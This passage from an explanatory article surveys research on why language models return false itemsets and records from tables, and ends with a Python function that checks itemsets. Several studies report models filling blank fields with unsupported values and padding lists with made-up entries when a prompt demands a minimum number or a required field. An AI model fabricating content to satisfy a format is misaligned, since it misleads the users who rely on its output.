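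The mean Jaccard similarity of 0.36 doesn't show how many pairs the agents wrongly accused, because both false pairs and omissions lower the score. The five-pair answer used earlier to explain precision and recall would score 0.19, mostly because it left out 11 pairs. A run that still produced no output after one retry scored zero. Results also often varied between repeated runs. For GPT-5.4 mini at its highest setting, the standard deviation was 81% of the mean, averaged over four versions of the task.

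The third study describes errors in real use. In *DataWeave*, Yousuf, Laxman and colleagues (2026) built a system that let journalists at *The Chronicle of Higher Education* ask questions about US government data on colleges. Early prototypes sometimes assumed that columns existed when they didn't, or produced misleading totals without any warning. A nonexistent column is the counterpart of an absent item. It is easier to notice than a total calculated from the wrong rows, because a database query that uses a nonexistent column normally fails with an error, while the wrong total produces none.

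The prototype answered 7% of 100 test questions correctly. Two later versions, in which an agent looked up the available columns and ran its own queries, reached 70.0% and 72.8% on 400 questions. The prototype also generated and ran code, so the improvement can't be due to code alone. The remaining error rate of nearly 30% includes more than invented data, since a valid query can still answer a slightly different question.

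### Would the strongest current models still fail on four rows?

For a table as small as the animal one, consistency may matter more than ability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on simple tasks without tools. The benchmark has no category for data tables, but its mathematical and algorithmic tasks include sorting lists, applying symbolic rules and obeying strict constraints. The tasks come in groups of four similar prompts. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts.

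GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic groups by this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell to 55.1%. These figures probably understate reliability on ordinary tasks, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

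GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all the benchmark's prompts correctly on a single try. If a model had that success rate on itemset prompts and its errors were independent, it would still have a 43% chance of giving at least one wrong answer among the 25 that Chadimová and colleagues collected for each table.

Two kinds of failure in the benchmark could also affect itemsets. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, which is the risk that the wrong-value animal table was meant to test. The other kind occurred in simple text procedures. Small models produced nearly all of the 132 failures on these tasks, and in 42 of the 132, the working contained the correct result but the final answer was different. A model could likewise find that {4 legs, omnivore} occurs only once and still report it as a pattern.

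Nobody appears to have repeated the itemset experiment on current models. GPT-5.1 is several versions behind and was given a different task. Judging by the symbolic tasks, the strongest models would probably find nearly all 47 itemsets and add few false ones, at least with high reasoning effort. Errors seem more likely at low effort, or in tables with hundreds of rows when the model can't run code. Checking the prediction for four rows with the original design would take only 75 short prompts per model.

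## Do the same errors appear when the output is a set of records?

A record is a row with named fields, such as "name: fox, legs: 4, diet: omnivore". People often ask for records, such as a spreadsheet made from a pile of invoices, a table of countries with their populations, or a thousand made-up customers for testing software. The spreadsheet has to match the invoices and the table of countries has to match the real world, but the made-up customers only have to follow rules, such as having a postcode that belongs to their city.

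Most errors in the itemset task have a counterpart in records. A row about an animal that isn't in the table resembles an absent item. A row that gives the rabbit two legs resembles an unobserved combination, since both values are in the table but belong to different animals. A missing row is an omission. Below-threshold itemsets have no direct counterpart, because a record only has to occur once. A model can, however, return rows that fail another condition the user set. Two more errors matter only for records. A model can fill in a field that the source leaves blank, and it can repeat a row, which in a list of invoices would double the bill.

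### The same row under three requests

Suppose a model returns a record for a badger that has four legs, warm blood and body hair, eats an omnivorous diet, breastfeeds its young and doesn't lay eggs. The next table shows whether this record and three others are acceptable under different requests. "Morvel" is a made-up name. The user who wants test data has said that all mammals must have warm blood.

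| Record returned | "Extract the omnivores from the animal table" | "List omnivorous mammals from memory" | "Invent omnivorous mammals as test data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Correct | Correct | Not invented |
| Badger | Fabricated row | Correct | Acceptable |
| Morvel, warm blood | Fabricated row | Fabricated animal | Acceptable |
| Morvel, cold blood | Fabricated row | Fabricated animal | Breaks the rule |

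The badger is an error only when the output is supposed to be extracted from the table. In the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues, that error is a context inconsistency. The morvel does not exist, so listing it from memory as a real animal is a factual fabrication, like their "Parisian tiger".

### Rows that the source doesn't contain

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured how often models add extra entries to a list. They gave 558 documents to eight open-weight models and asked for every item of one kind, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. On documents with at most four such items, 34.5% of the lists were too long. When a document had none, the models still listed something 34.9% of the time. Counting entries also misses some errors, since a list that omits a real request and adds a false one has the right length.

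About 65% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as a sentence from an email that doesn't ask for anything, and about 30% were made up. The second figure is uncertain because, in a hand-checked sample, only 69% of the entries that the sorting program labeled as invented actually were. Barali and Paudel also cite two audits in which invention was much rarer. In one, text absent from the input made up at most 4.3% of GPT-4's errors on four extraction tasks. In the other, 1.2% of the false entries that a model extracted from reports on cyber threats had no support in the report.

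These results don't transfer directly to tables of records, because each entry was a single piece of text rather than a row with several fields. All eight models were also small enough to run on one graphics processor.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called ExtractBench, test full records. The larger one, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, covers 370 business documents and comes from LlamaIndex, a company whose own product ranked first. Its scoring program pairs each returned record with the most similar correct one. Extra or duplicated records then lower only precision, missing records lower only recall, and misread values lower both. On documents of more than 50 pages, four of the 14 systems scored as follows:

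| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.2% | 33.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 87.5% |

Missing records were therefore a bigger problem than added ones, especially for the two models that had to answer in a single call. The other two systems, Codex and Claude Code, can write and run programs. But on documents of up to ten pages, precision and recall differed by less than one point for all four systems.

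Added or duplicated records can also outnumber missing ones. This happened with a commercial extraction service called Extend, which had a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 80.9% on documents of 11 to 50 pages. The gap between precision and recall doesn't measure how many records a system added, because additions and omissions cancel out.

### Blank fields that the model fills in

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in a field: omission, where the output lacks a value that the source has, and hallucination, where the output supplies a value that the source lacks. The paper separates them because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination can put false information into whatever system uses the output.

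A value wrongly filled into a blank field can look natural. One document that Zhang and colleagues used is a health insurer's payment statement, which gives a status for each claim but leaves the status of the individual services blank. Datalab, another extraction service, copied "APPROVES" from an approved claim into the blank field for its service. The service may well have been approved too, but the statement doesn't show that. GPT-5.4 Nano put part of a section heading in the same field, which a reader would notice more easily.

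Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, measured how often this happens with 49 handwritten maternity records from South Africa. Their prompt told the models not to infer missing information. For every model, the reported "hallucination rate" equals 100% minus the accuracy on blank fields, so it is in effect the share of blanks that the model filled in:

| Model | Blank fields filled in |
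|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% |

The form has 194 fields. If half of them were blank, even GPT-5.4's rate would mean about six unsupported entries per patient.

The instructions may have caused some of these entries, though. The fields with the highest rates, between 96% and 100%, were the method of estimating the due date, family history of diabetes, family history of tuberculosis, and HIV status at the first visit. Pather and colleagues suggest that models mistook the layout of the due-date checkboxes for a tick. But their prompt also told models to write "0" for an empty box in the due-date and family-history fields. If the reference answers leave those boxes blank, a model that followed the instruction would count as hallucinating. For HIV status, the permitted answers included "Un-known",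 which a model might choose for a blank field.

The output format can make models invent missing values far more often. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions that the input couldn't answer. Making the fields compulsory raised the fabrication rate to 100% in ten of them.

### Whole tables from memory

If the prompt contains no source, the model has to produce both the rows and their values from what it learned in training. In *RelationalFactQA*, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) tested this with 696 questions whose answers are tables, averaging 27 rows and five columns. They generated 71% of the questions from YAGO, a public knowledge base, and adapted the rest from existing collections of database questions. Nine models answered without web search or other tools. The researchers' software kept prompting each model for more rows until it had none to add, so a short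 first reply didn't count as the whole answer.

They scored the answers in two ways. The cell score is an F1 score, the average of precision and recall introduced earlier, for individual values regardless of their row. The row score is the share of expected rows that the output contains with every value correct. If a model reproduced the animal table but swapped the diets of the rabbit and the platypus, all 28 values would still be present, so the cell score would be 1. Only the human and fox rows would be fully correct, so the row score would be 0.5. Both scores allow small differences in spelling and accept numbers within 10% of the correct value.

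The researchers also tried splitting the task, so that the model recalled a broad table and a program then filtered it. These are some of the results:

| Model and method | Cell score | Row score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain question | 0.654 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4.1, split task | 0.693 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-235B, plain question | 0.613 | 0.225 |
| Qwen3-235B, split task | 0.651 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain question | 0.609 | 0.149 |
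| Mistral 7B, plain question | 0.440 | 0.076 |

GPT-4.1's 0.247 was the best row score of any model and method. Splitting the task raised its cell score but lowered its row score.

A model can get a low row score without attaching values to the wrong rows. If each of five values in a row had a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 12% of rows would be completely right. GPT-4.1 did about twice as well, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in some rows. The row score also doesn't measure how many rows a model made up, because it only counts how many of the expected rows are present. Invented rows lower the cell score, but so do omissions and wrong values.

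The most interesting finding is that models fail to put facts in a table that they can recall on their own. In one example, a model listed large US counties with their states and areas, and gave Maricopa County 8,500 square miles. When the researchers asked only for the area of Maricopa County, the model correctly answered 9,224. (The example is milder than it looks, since 8,500 is within 10% of the correct value and the benchmark would accept it.)

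In a second, more convincing test, the researchers asked for the same fact, such as a county's state, while increasing the number of columns in the requested table from one to 50. Accuracy on that fact fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.2, regardless of where its column was in the table. The models could evidently produce the correct states, so the size of the output must have caused most of the errors.

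Conditions also made the task harder. GPT-4.1's average of the two scores was 0.85 on the ten questions without a condition and 0.39 on those with a numerical one, although a wrong row on the numerical questions could come from either a misremembered fact or a missed condition. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can recall.

A wrong area for a real county is a factual contradiction in the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues, and a county that doesn't exist would be a factual fabrication. An outside source is the right check here, unlike with the animal table.

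### Rows that are supposed to be invented

Companies and researchers generate synthetic records when real ones are scarce or too private to share. The usual notion of a data error doesn't fit these records. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as a cell that differs from the same cell in the correct version of the table, but an invented customer has no correct age to compare against.

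A synthetic record can also be too close to a real one. In *Creation begins with understanding*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, because a very small distance suggests that the generator has memorized someone's data. An exact copy of a patient's record, which is ideal in an extraction task, could expose the patient if it appeared in a synthetic dataset.

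An invented row can still be impossible. Many tables have functional dependencies, in which the value in one column fixes the value in another. If each postcode belongs to one city, then for any two rows t and u:

t[postcode] = u[postcode] ⇒ t[city] = u[city]

A postcode determines the city, but a city can have many postcodes. A synthetic customer's address can be fictional, but her record shouldn't pair a Boston postcode with Chicago. That row would be useless for testing software that calculates delivery routes, and a model trained on it would learn a false pattern.

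Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, describe other rules of this kind for a table of online orders. The subtotal must equal the unit price times the quantity, delivery can't come before the order, and a paid digital product must arrive by email, download or in an app. They measure how often rows break a rule h by its violation rate:

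VR(h) = |V_h| / |A_h|

A_h is the set of rows the rule applies to, and V_h is the set of those rows that break it. The rule about digital products doesn't apply to shoes, so shoe orders are in neither set.

*Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports violation rates for Adult, a widely used census table that records education twice, as a diploma label and as a number of years. Each of the 16 labels goes with exactly one number. Three generators each produced 32,561 rows:

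| Generator | Different label-number pairs (real table: 16) | Rows with a wrong pair | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTreeFormer | 16 | 19,896 | 61.1% |
| TabDiff | 30 | 62 | 0.19% |
| REaLTabFormer | 19 | 3 | 0.009% |

None of these is a general-purpose chatbot. TabDiff is a diffusion model, while the other two use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The results therefore show that generators can break such rules, but not how often ChatGPT would break them.

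TabTreeFormer's table has the right number of pairs, but most of its rows are wrong. If all 16 labels occur in it, each label always goes with the same number, though often the wrong one. The table would then satisfy the formal definition of a functional dependency while contradicting the real relationship between diplomas and years. Comparing synthetic rows only with each other would miss this, so a check needs the real pairs.

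*Synthesis Without Training* reports that the three usual quality scores for synthetic tables didn't reveal any of the violations. It also argues that rare violations can be worse than common ones because spot checks miss them. Someone who read 100 random rows would have a 17% chance of seeing one of TabDiff's 62 bad rows, and less than a 1% chance of seeing one of REaLTabFormer's three.

Other studies describe the same weakness in generators built on language models. *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (Umesh, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) reports that synthetic tables often preserve such dependencies poorly. Its tests included GReaT, a language model fine-tuned to write table rows. *Not All Features Deserve Attention* (2025) gives the example of one customer ID with several conflicting sets of personal details.

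Rules taken from real data can be wrong, especially if the table is small. In the animal table, diet determines whether an animal lays eggs: the carnivore does, and the herbivore and the omnivores don't. A synthetic lion that is a carnivore and lays no eggs would break this rule, even though that describes real lions correctly. Zhao and colleagues use two tests to guard against weak rules. At most 0.5% of the real rows to which a rule applies may break it, and a rule about categories must apply to at least 0.5% of all rows, a requirement they compare to support in association-rule mining. The rule about eggs would pass both tests, because it applies to all four animals and none of them breaks it. More rows, or some knowledge of animals, would be needed to show that the rule is a coincidence.

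## Why do models return entries the table does not support?

There are four main candidate explanations. Models may count badly, they may rely on what they already know about animals, they may lose track of a table once it is written as a line of text, or something in their training or the prompt may lead them to answer when they should not. More than one of these can be true. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that only resemble itemset extraction.

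### Counting without written working

Take the pair {4 legs, no eggs}, which the original CSV writes as {4, false}. To decide whether it is frequent, a model has to find two values in each row, check that both match and keep a running total:

| Row | Legs = 4? | Eggs = false? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | yes | yes | 1 |
| human | no | yes | 1 |
| fox | yes | yes | 2 |
| platypus | yes | no | 2 |

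The pair's total reaches the threshold of 2, so it belongs on the list. If the model overlooks the fox, it wrongly leaves the pair out. The true total for {4 legs, omnivore} is 1, so counting one row too many produces a false itemset. A request for triples leaves 16 candidates even after Apriori has discarded the rest, and checking them takes 64 row checks. The prompt from Chadimová and colleagues asks only for the finished list.

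Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied how models count with and without written reasoning. They scattered up to 20 short records through a long passage and asked how many there were. Most of their 12 comparisons were between a model with reasoning switched on and the same model with it off. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the models without reasoning had a median accuracy of 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. Averaged over all counts and passage lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

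Attention is the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A model that answers at once spreads its attention over all the records and forms an imprecise internal estimate of the count, while a model that writes the records out attends to them one at a time. From the internal activity of Qwen3-8B at a given record, Shan and colleagues could tell how far the count had got 98% of the time with written working and 46% of the time without it. When they switched off the attention heads (small parallel units) that do the one-at-a-time lookup, the model's rate of failing to find the next record rose by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they switched off other heads in the same layers.

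Another test was closer to computing support, because only some records counted. Each passage held ten records, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and the question was about only one kind. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 32% of these questions correctly and the small Gemma 4 E4B answered 30%. With reasoning, Qwen reached 96% and Gemma 62%. Computing support is harder still, since a row counts only if two or more values match.

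Models can also make mistakes when they write out their steps. Once Qwen had listed the records, it took the final number from its own list. Erasing its internal representation of the original records left accuracy at 97%, while erasing its representation of the list cut accuracy to 1%, so a mistake in the written steps is likely to carry over to the answer. *ASTRA* (2026) describes such a case in a table of 46 expense records, 26 of which had no summary. One method went through the rows in writing, treated some filled cells as empty and counted 29 records without a summary. In *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of table questions, mistakes in counts and sums were typically small and came from skipping rows or counting them twice.

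These findings do not suggest that four rows are difficult. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the typical model handled three records without trouble, even without showing its working. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B counted the items in plain lists of up to 20 with 100% accuracy. If counting causes the errors in the animal table, the difficulty must be in matching several values for many candidates, because the totals never exceed four.

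Researchers also disagree about where in the network a count fails. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reviews several explanations, including tokens that obscure the units to be counted, attention that loses resolution as the list grows, and errors that arise only when the model turns a count into output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) supports the last explanation. A simple formula fitted to the activity in a model's middle layers recovered the correct count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), even though the model then wrote a wrong number. But a network doesn't necessarily use a count that researchers can read from it. Shan and colleagues could also read a running count from their models, but altering the activity in the corresponding direction did not reliably change the answer.

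A model might also skip most of the counting. Six items in the animal table are frequent. Every frequent itemset consists of frequent items, so a model that found those six and listed every combination of them would return all 47 correct itemsets. It would also return the same 15 false ones as a model that miscounted {4 legs, omnivore}. This shortcut works equally well with words or codes, and it fits Llama 3.1 405B's totals for the hashed table as well as a repeated miscount does. We would need the model's working, or its count for {4 legs, omnivore}, to tell the two explanations apart.

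### Knowledge that competes with the table

A language model trained on a lot of text about foxes may pair "fox" with "carnivore" even though the table lists the fox as an omnivore. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used business processes to test for this kind of interference. A process model is a diagram of the order of steps in a process. In a normal sales order, for example, a customer's inquiry comes first and the confirmation last.

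The researchers took four processes of 8 to 24 steps and made two altered versions of each. One ran backwards, so the sales order process began with the confirmation. The other kept the structure but shuffled the step names at random. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 had to draw each process from either a written description or an event log, which lists the steps that occurred in each case. The researchers compared every result with the normal, reversed and shuffled versions. If the source was altered but the result most resembled the normal process, they counted it as a clear case of the model's knowledge overriding the evidence.

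With ten models, four processes and two odd versions, there were 80 chances for this to happen in each condition:

| Source | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to ignore background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 (34%) | 13 (16%) |
| Event log | 20 (25%) | 10 (13%) |

Models that did well on normal processes could still do badly on altered ones. With written descriptions and the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average similarity to the correct diagram for normal processes, at 0.80, but it fell to 0.33 for the reversed versions and 0.11 for the shuffled ones. Results also varied greatly between processes. Under the same conditions, all ten models reverted to the normal order for the reversed booking process, and none did for reversed complaint handling. Because there were only four processes, a different selection could easily have changed the overall percentages.

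The prompts also listed every step name, so the study measured ordering errors and gave models little opportunity to invent steps. It had no equivalent of an absent item and did not require models to apply a threshold.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran a test closer to the wrong-value animal table. They altered a football database, giving countries the wrong capitals and players the wrong nationalities, for instance, and asked 214 questions about the real and altered versions. GPT-5.4 Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up a row in one table. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered version when it had to connect tables, and 19 points lower when the question also required steps such as sorting, comparing or counting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only about 5 points on these hardest questions. In many of the answers that changed, the model cited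 real-world facts in its explanation. The prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so these gaps may overstate the problem for models that work through a question first.

Models apparently rely on what they already know when the table is hard to work through. That would fit GPT-4o's results on the animal table, where twice as many answers contained false itemsets when the table's values were wrong as when they were true, although the numbers are small.

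Prior knowledge can't explain Llama's errors on the hashed table. A code such as D11884 has no familiar associations, yet Llama gave 20 answers with false itemsets there, compared with 8 on the true table. If prior knowledge had been the main cause of Llama's errors, removing all meaning should have reduced them. The higher recall doesn't support this explanation either, since a model that lists more itemsets will find more of the correct ones.

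The meaning of the items in a list may help a model count them as well as mislead it. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count items in lists that differed only in the kind of item, such as cities, chemicals, phone numbers or emojis. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest kind of item than on the hardest. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, so the paper's headline figure of over 40% describes only o3. Putting a tag around every item left o3's gap unchanged, which suggests that difficulty separating the items didn't cause it.

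In another test, Ríos-García and colleagues scrambled the tokens inside each item, which destroyed its meaning but not its length, and accuracy fell. Llama may have returned extra false itemsets from the hashed table for a similar reason, because codes are harder to keep apart than words like "omnivore" and "hot". They also found that training a model on unrelated data changed which kinds of item it counted well. If counting is that unstable, it is less surprising that hashing affected Llama and GPT-4o so differently.

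### What happens when a table becomes text

A table loses its row-and-column layout when it enters a prompt, and Li, Han and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* that this leads to errors inside the network. They examined two of the network's components, attention and the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token's internal representation separately and hold much of what the model learned in training.

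The main experiment tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt contained up to 20 facts in the form "Conspiracy release_year 2001", including those needed for the answer. Each answer received two scores.

Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) measures where the model's attention goes while it writes the answer. Let S be the facts that most directly connect the question to the correct answer, and S̄ the other facts. With α_S and α_S̄ as the shares of attention that each receives:

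SSR = average of (α_S − α_S̄) over all layers, attention heads and answer tokens

A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the direct connection, and −1 means that none does.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the facts it was given. For answer token t, let h_t be that state near the end of the network, and g_i the model's representation of supporting fact i:

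SAS(t) = max_i cos(h_t, g_i)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. An answer's score is the average over its tokens. Li and colleagues interpret a low SAS as a sign that the feed-forward layers have drifted from the supplied facts towards memory. But attention also contributes to h_t, so the score doesn't isolate the feed-forward layers.

Wrong answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS on average, though both differences were slight. The correlation with correctness was only 0.05 in size for SSR and 0.15 for SAS. The researchers then split the answers at the median of each score, and did the same for 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, whose cells they had turned into similar short facts:

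| Group of answers | Wrong, film facts | Wrong, tables |
|---|---|---|
| Low SSR, high SAS | 5.0% | 80.9% |
| High SSR, high SAS | 9.5% | 84.1% |
| High SSR, low SAS | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Low SSR, low SAS | 22.2% | 87.5% |

Low alignment goes with more errors for the film facts. The role of attention is less clear, because among low-alignment answers, those with *less* concentrated attention were wrong twice as often. For tables, the scores barely matter, and even the best group was wrong four times out of five.

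Li and colleagues also trained a program to predict wrong answers from the two scores. Its AUC was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the best alternatives they tried reached only 0.69 and 0.50. AUC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. But they trained and tested the program on film facts, so the figures don't apply to tables. Also, S is defined using the correct answer, so only someone who already knows that answer can compute the scores as described.

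The study is observational, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether low alignment produces errors or a hard question produces both. The researchers also did not test the model on the same facts in a form that kept their structure, so the study can't show that flattening made anything worse. The pattern did recur in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on film facts, so it isn't limited to one old model.

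Other studies of attention report different results. *From Table to Cell* (2026) compared models' attention with the cells that people had marked as relevant. Models that read from left to right, as most chatbots do, matched people less closely than models that can look both ways. When asked how many plants were in Algeria, one left-to-right model spread its attention over irrelevant rows. Li and colleagues, by contrast, associate errors with too much focus. Wang and colleagues found that models do concentrate on the cells relevant to a question.

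All of these studies used questions that depend on a few cells. An itemset request depends on nearly the whole table, so it isn't obvious what well-directed attention would look like. The animal table also avoids the most familiar hazard of flattening, which is losing track of columns. Since "false" appears only in the eggs column, a model can count it correctly without knowing the column's name, and only has to know where each row ends. If flattening does cause false itemsets here, it is probably because the model mixes up neighbouring rows, for example by joining the human's 2 legs to the fox's name.

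### Pressure to give an answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because training and testing reward guessing. The two parts of their argument apply to different degrees when the model can see the table.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid answer with the simpler job of judging whether a given answer is valid. They prove that, up to some correction terms, a model's rate of wrong output is at least twice its rate of error on a particular test of that kind:

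rate of wrong output ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged answers

Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out, so it misjudges which answers are correct and gives wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

That explanation doesn't fit the animal table, where the prompt contains every fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a different theory of errors about patternless facts, but it doesn't fit the table either. They prove that a model with limited memory makes the best use of it by accepting some falsehoods with full confidence. But they also say that memory is no longer the limiting factor once a model can consult outside information, and a table in the prompt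 is outside information.

Kalai and colleagues put errors about text in plain view, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", in a category they call "poor models". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, avoided that mistake by spelling the word out. The inequality still holds for such cases, but it doesn't explain why a model is poor at counting, so it adds little to the research on attention.

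The second part of the argument is that the tests used after pretraining reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed are scored this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who optimize for these tests end up with models that guess.

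A model can be unsure of a count just as it can be unsure of a birthday, so this part could apply to itemsets. But the incentive depends on how the scorer marks a list. Suppose a model thinks that {4 legs, omnivore} is frequent with probability p, and the scorer gives one point for each correct itemset and takes away c points for each false one. Listing the pair pays if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

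If wrong entries carry no penalty, the model should list every itemset that has any chance of being frequent, but if each one loses a point, it should list only those that are more likely than not to be frequent. The same threshold applies if the scorer accepts only a perfect list and the model's uncertainty about each itemset is independent of the others. All-or-nothing marking therefore encourages a model to guess a birthday it doesn't know, but not to pad a list with unlikely itemsets.

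Someone who doesn't know a birthday can only guess or abstain, but a model that is unsure about {4 legs, omnivore} can count the rows again. Nobody has tested whether rewarding guesses in training affects itemset errors. A lower threshold for including itemsets would produce longer lists, like Llama's from the hashed table, but so would the shortcut through single items.

### Requests that demand a certain number

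Pressure can also come from the prompt, and the evidence for this is better. When Barali and Paudel added a minimum of three or five entries to the prompt and the document contained fewer, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. The minimum had no such effect when the document contained enough entries, and stating a maximum in the same place barely changed the results. The cause must therefore have been the gap between the required minimum and the number of entries in the document.

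One email contained a single request, but the prompt required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". The equivalent with a table would be padding a list with itemsets that occur in too few rows.

Telling a model how many items to expect can change how many it reports, even if it isn't asked for that number. Barali and Paudel describe an experiment by Yang (2026), who told models how many errors to expect in passages by learners of English. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, the number of errors that four GPT and Claude models reported rose by 82% to 94% as much. The number that Gemini models reported hardly changed.

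A form with a required field has a similar effect. Usman showed GPT-5.5 a social media post with no visible replies and asked about the mood of the replies. In free text, it said there was no reply data 98% of the time. When the answer had to fill a required field, it invented a mood in all 40 trials. But when Usman required a minimum number of entries, GPT-5.5 made up content in only 3 of 20 trials, so strong models don't fabricate under every format requirement.

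A quota can't explain the false itemsets in the animal experiment, because the prompt doesn't state how many to return, whereas GPT-5.1 was asked for exactly ten rules. The animal prompt does contain a placeholder for the model to replace with itemsets, which might lead it to return some even when none are correct. The experiment didn't test this, because each of the five lengths has at least two correct answers. Asking for itemsets of length 6 would be a simple test, since the table has none.

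### Which errors each cause predicts

With a threshold of 2, a model needs to overcount by only one row to return a below-threshold itemset, but by two to return an unobserved combination. Poor counting should therefore produce far more below-threshold itemsets than unobserved combinations. It should also cause omissions, but it should not produce items absent from the table. Prior knowledge should produce combinations that fit real animals, such as {fox, carnivore}, whether or not the items share a row. In the wrong-value table, it could also produce absent items such as {hot}.

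| Cause | Errors to expect in the animal table | Tested on itemsets? | Evidence from similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor counting | Below-threshold itemsets and omissions | Only indirectly, by trying reasoning models | Counting records in long passages, including by category |
| Combining frequent items without counting them together | Itemsets with both 4 legs and omnivore | No, though it fits Llama's totals | None |
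| Prior knowledge | Familiar but unobserved combinations, and absent items if the values are wrong | Yes, with wrong and hashed values | Process diagrams and an altered football database |
| Flattening | Unobserved combinations and miscounts from mixed-up rows | No, every prompt used CSV | Correlations with attention and internal states |
| Rewards for guessing | Extra itemsets that the model is unsure about | No | A theoretical argument, mainly about recalled facts |
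| A required number of results | Extra itemsets, mostly made of real items | No | Lists from documents with too few items |

Chadimová and colleagues thus tested only prior knowledge directly, and their results for Llama count against it as the main cause.

Sorting the false itemsets in the published transcripts by type would narrow down the possible explanations. Miscounting would not easily explain items that are absent from the table, and combinations that never occur in any row would point to prior knowledge or mixed-up rows. If nearly all the false itemsets contain both "4 legs" and "omnivore", the model either miscounted that pair or never counted it.

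## How can false itemsets and records be caught or prevented?

If the table is available as data, a short program can test every itemset a model returns and remove the false ones. Chadimová and colleagues tried two other remedies, hashing and step-by-step reasoning, but models still returned false itemsets with both. They argue that prompting alone is useful where the data exist only in natural language or where nobody can run a program. But their own experiment used data already in a table, so an exact check was possible.

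### Testing each itemset

The Python function below takes an itemset, the rows of the table (each as a set of values), the support threshold and the length the user asked for:

```python
def check(itemset, rows, threshold, length):
    known = set().union(*rows)
    if not itemset <= known:
        return "absent item"
    support = sum(itemset <= row for row in rows)
    if support == 0:
        return "unobserved combination"
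    if support < threshold:
        return "below-threshold itemset"
    if len(itemset) != length:
        return "wrong length"
    return "correct"
```

Between two Python sets, `<=` means "is a subset of". The function looks for items that aren't in the table, counts the rows that contain the whole itemset, and compares that count with the threshold. These are its results for a request for pairs with a support of at least 2, using the values as they appear in the CSV:

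| Itemset returned | All items in the table? | Support | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| {feathers, hot} | No | 0 | Absent item |
| {2, carnivore} | Yes | 0 | Unobserved combination |
| {4, omnivore} | Yes | 1 | Below-threshold itemset |
| {4, hot, yes} | Yes | 3 | Wrong length |
| {4, hot} | Yes | 3 | Correct |

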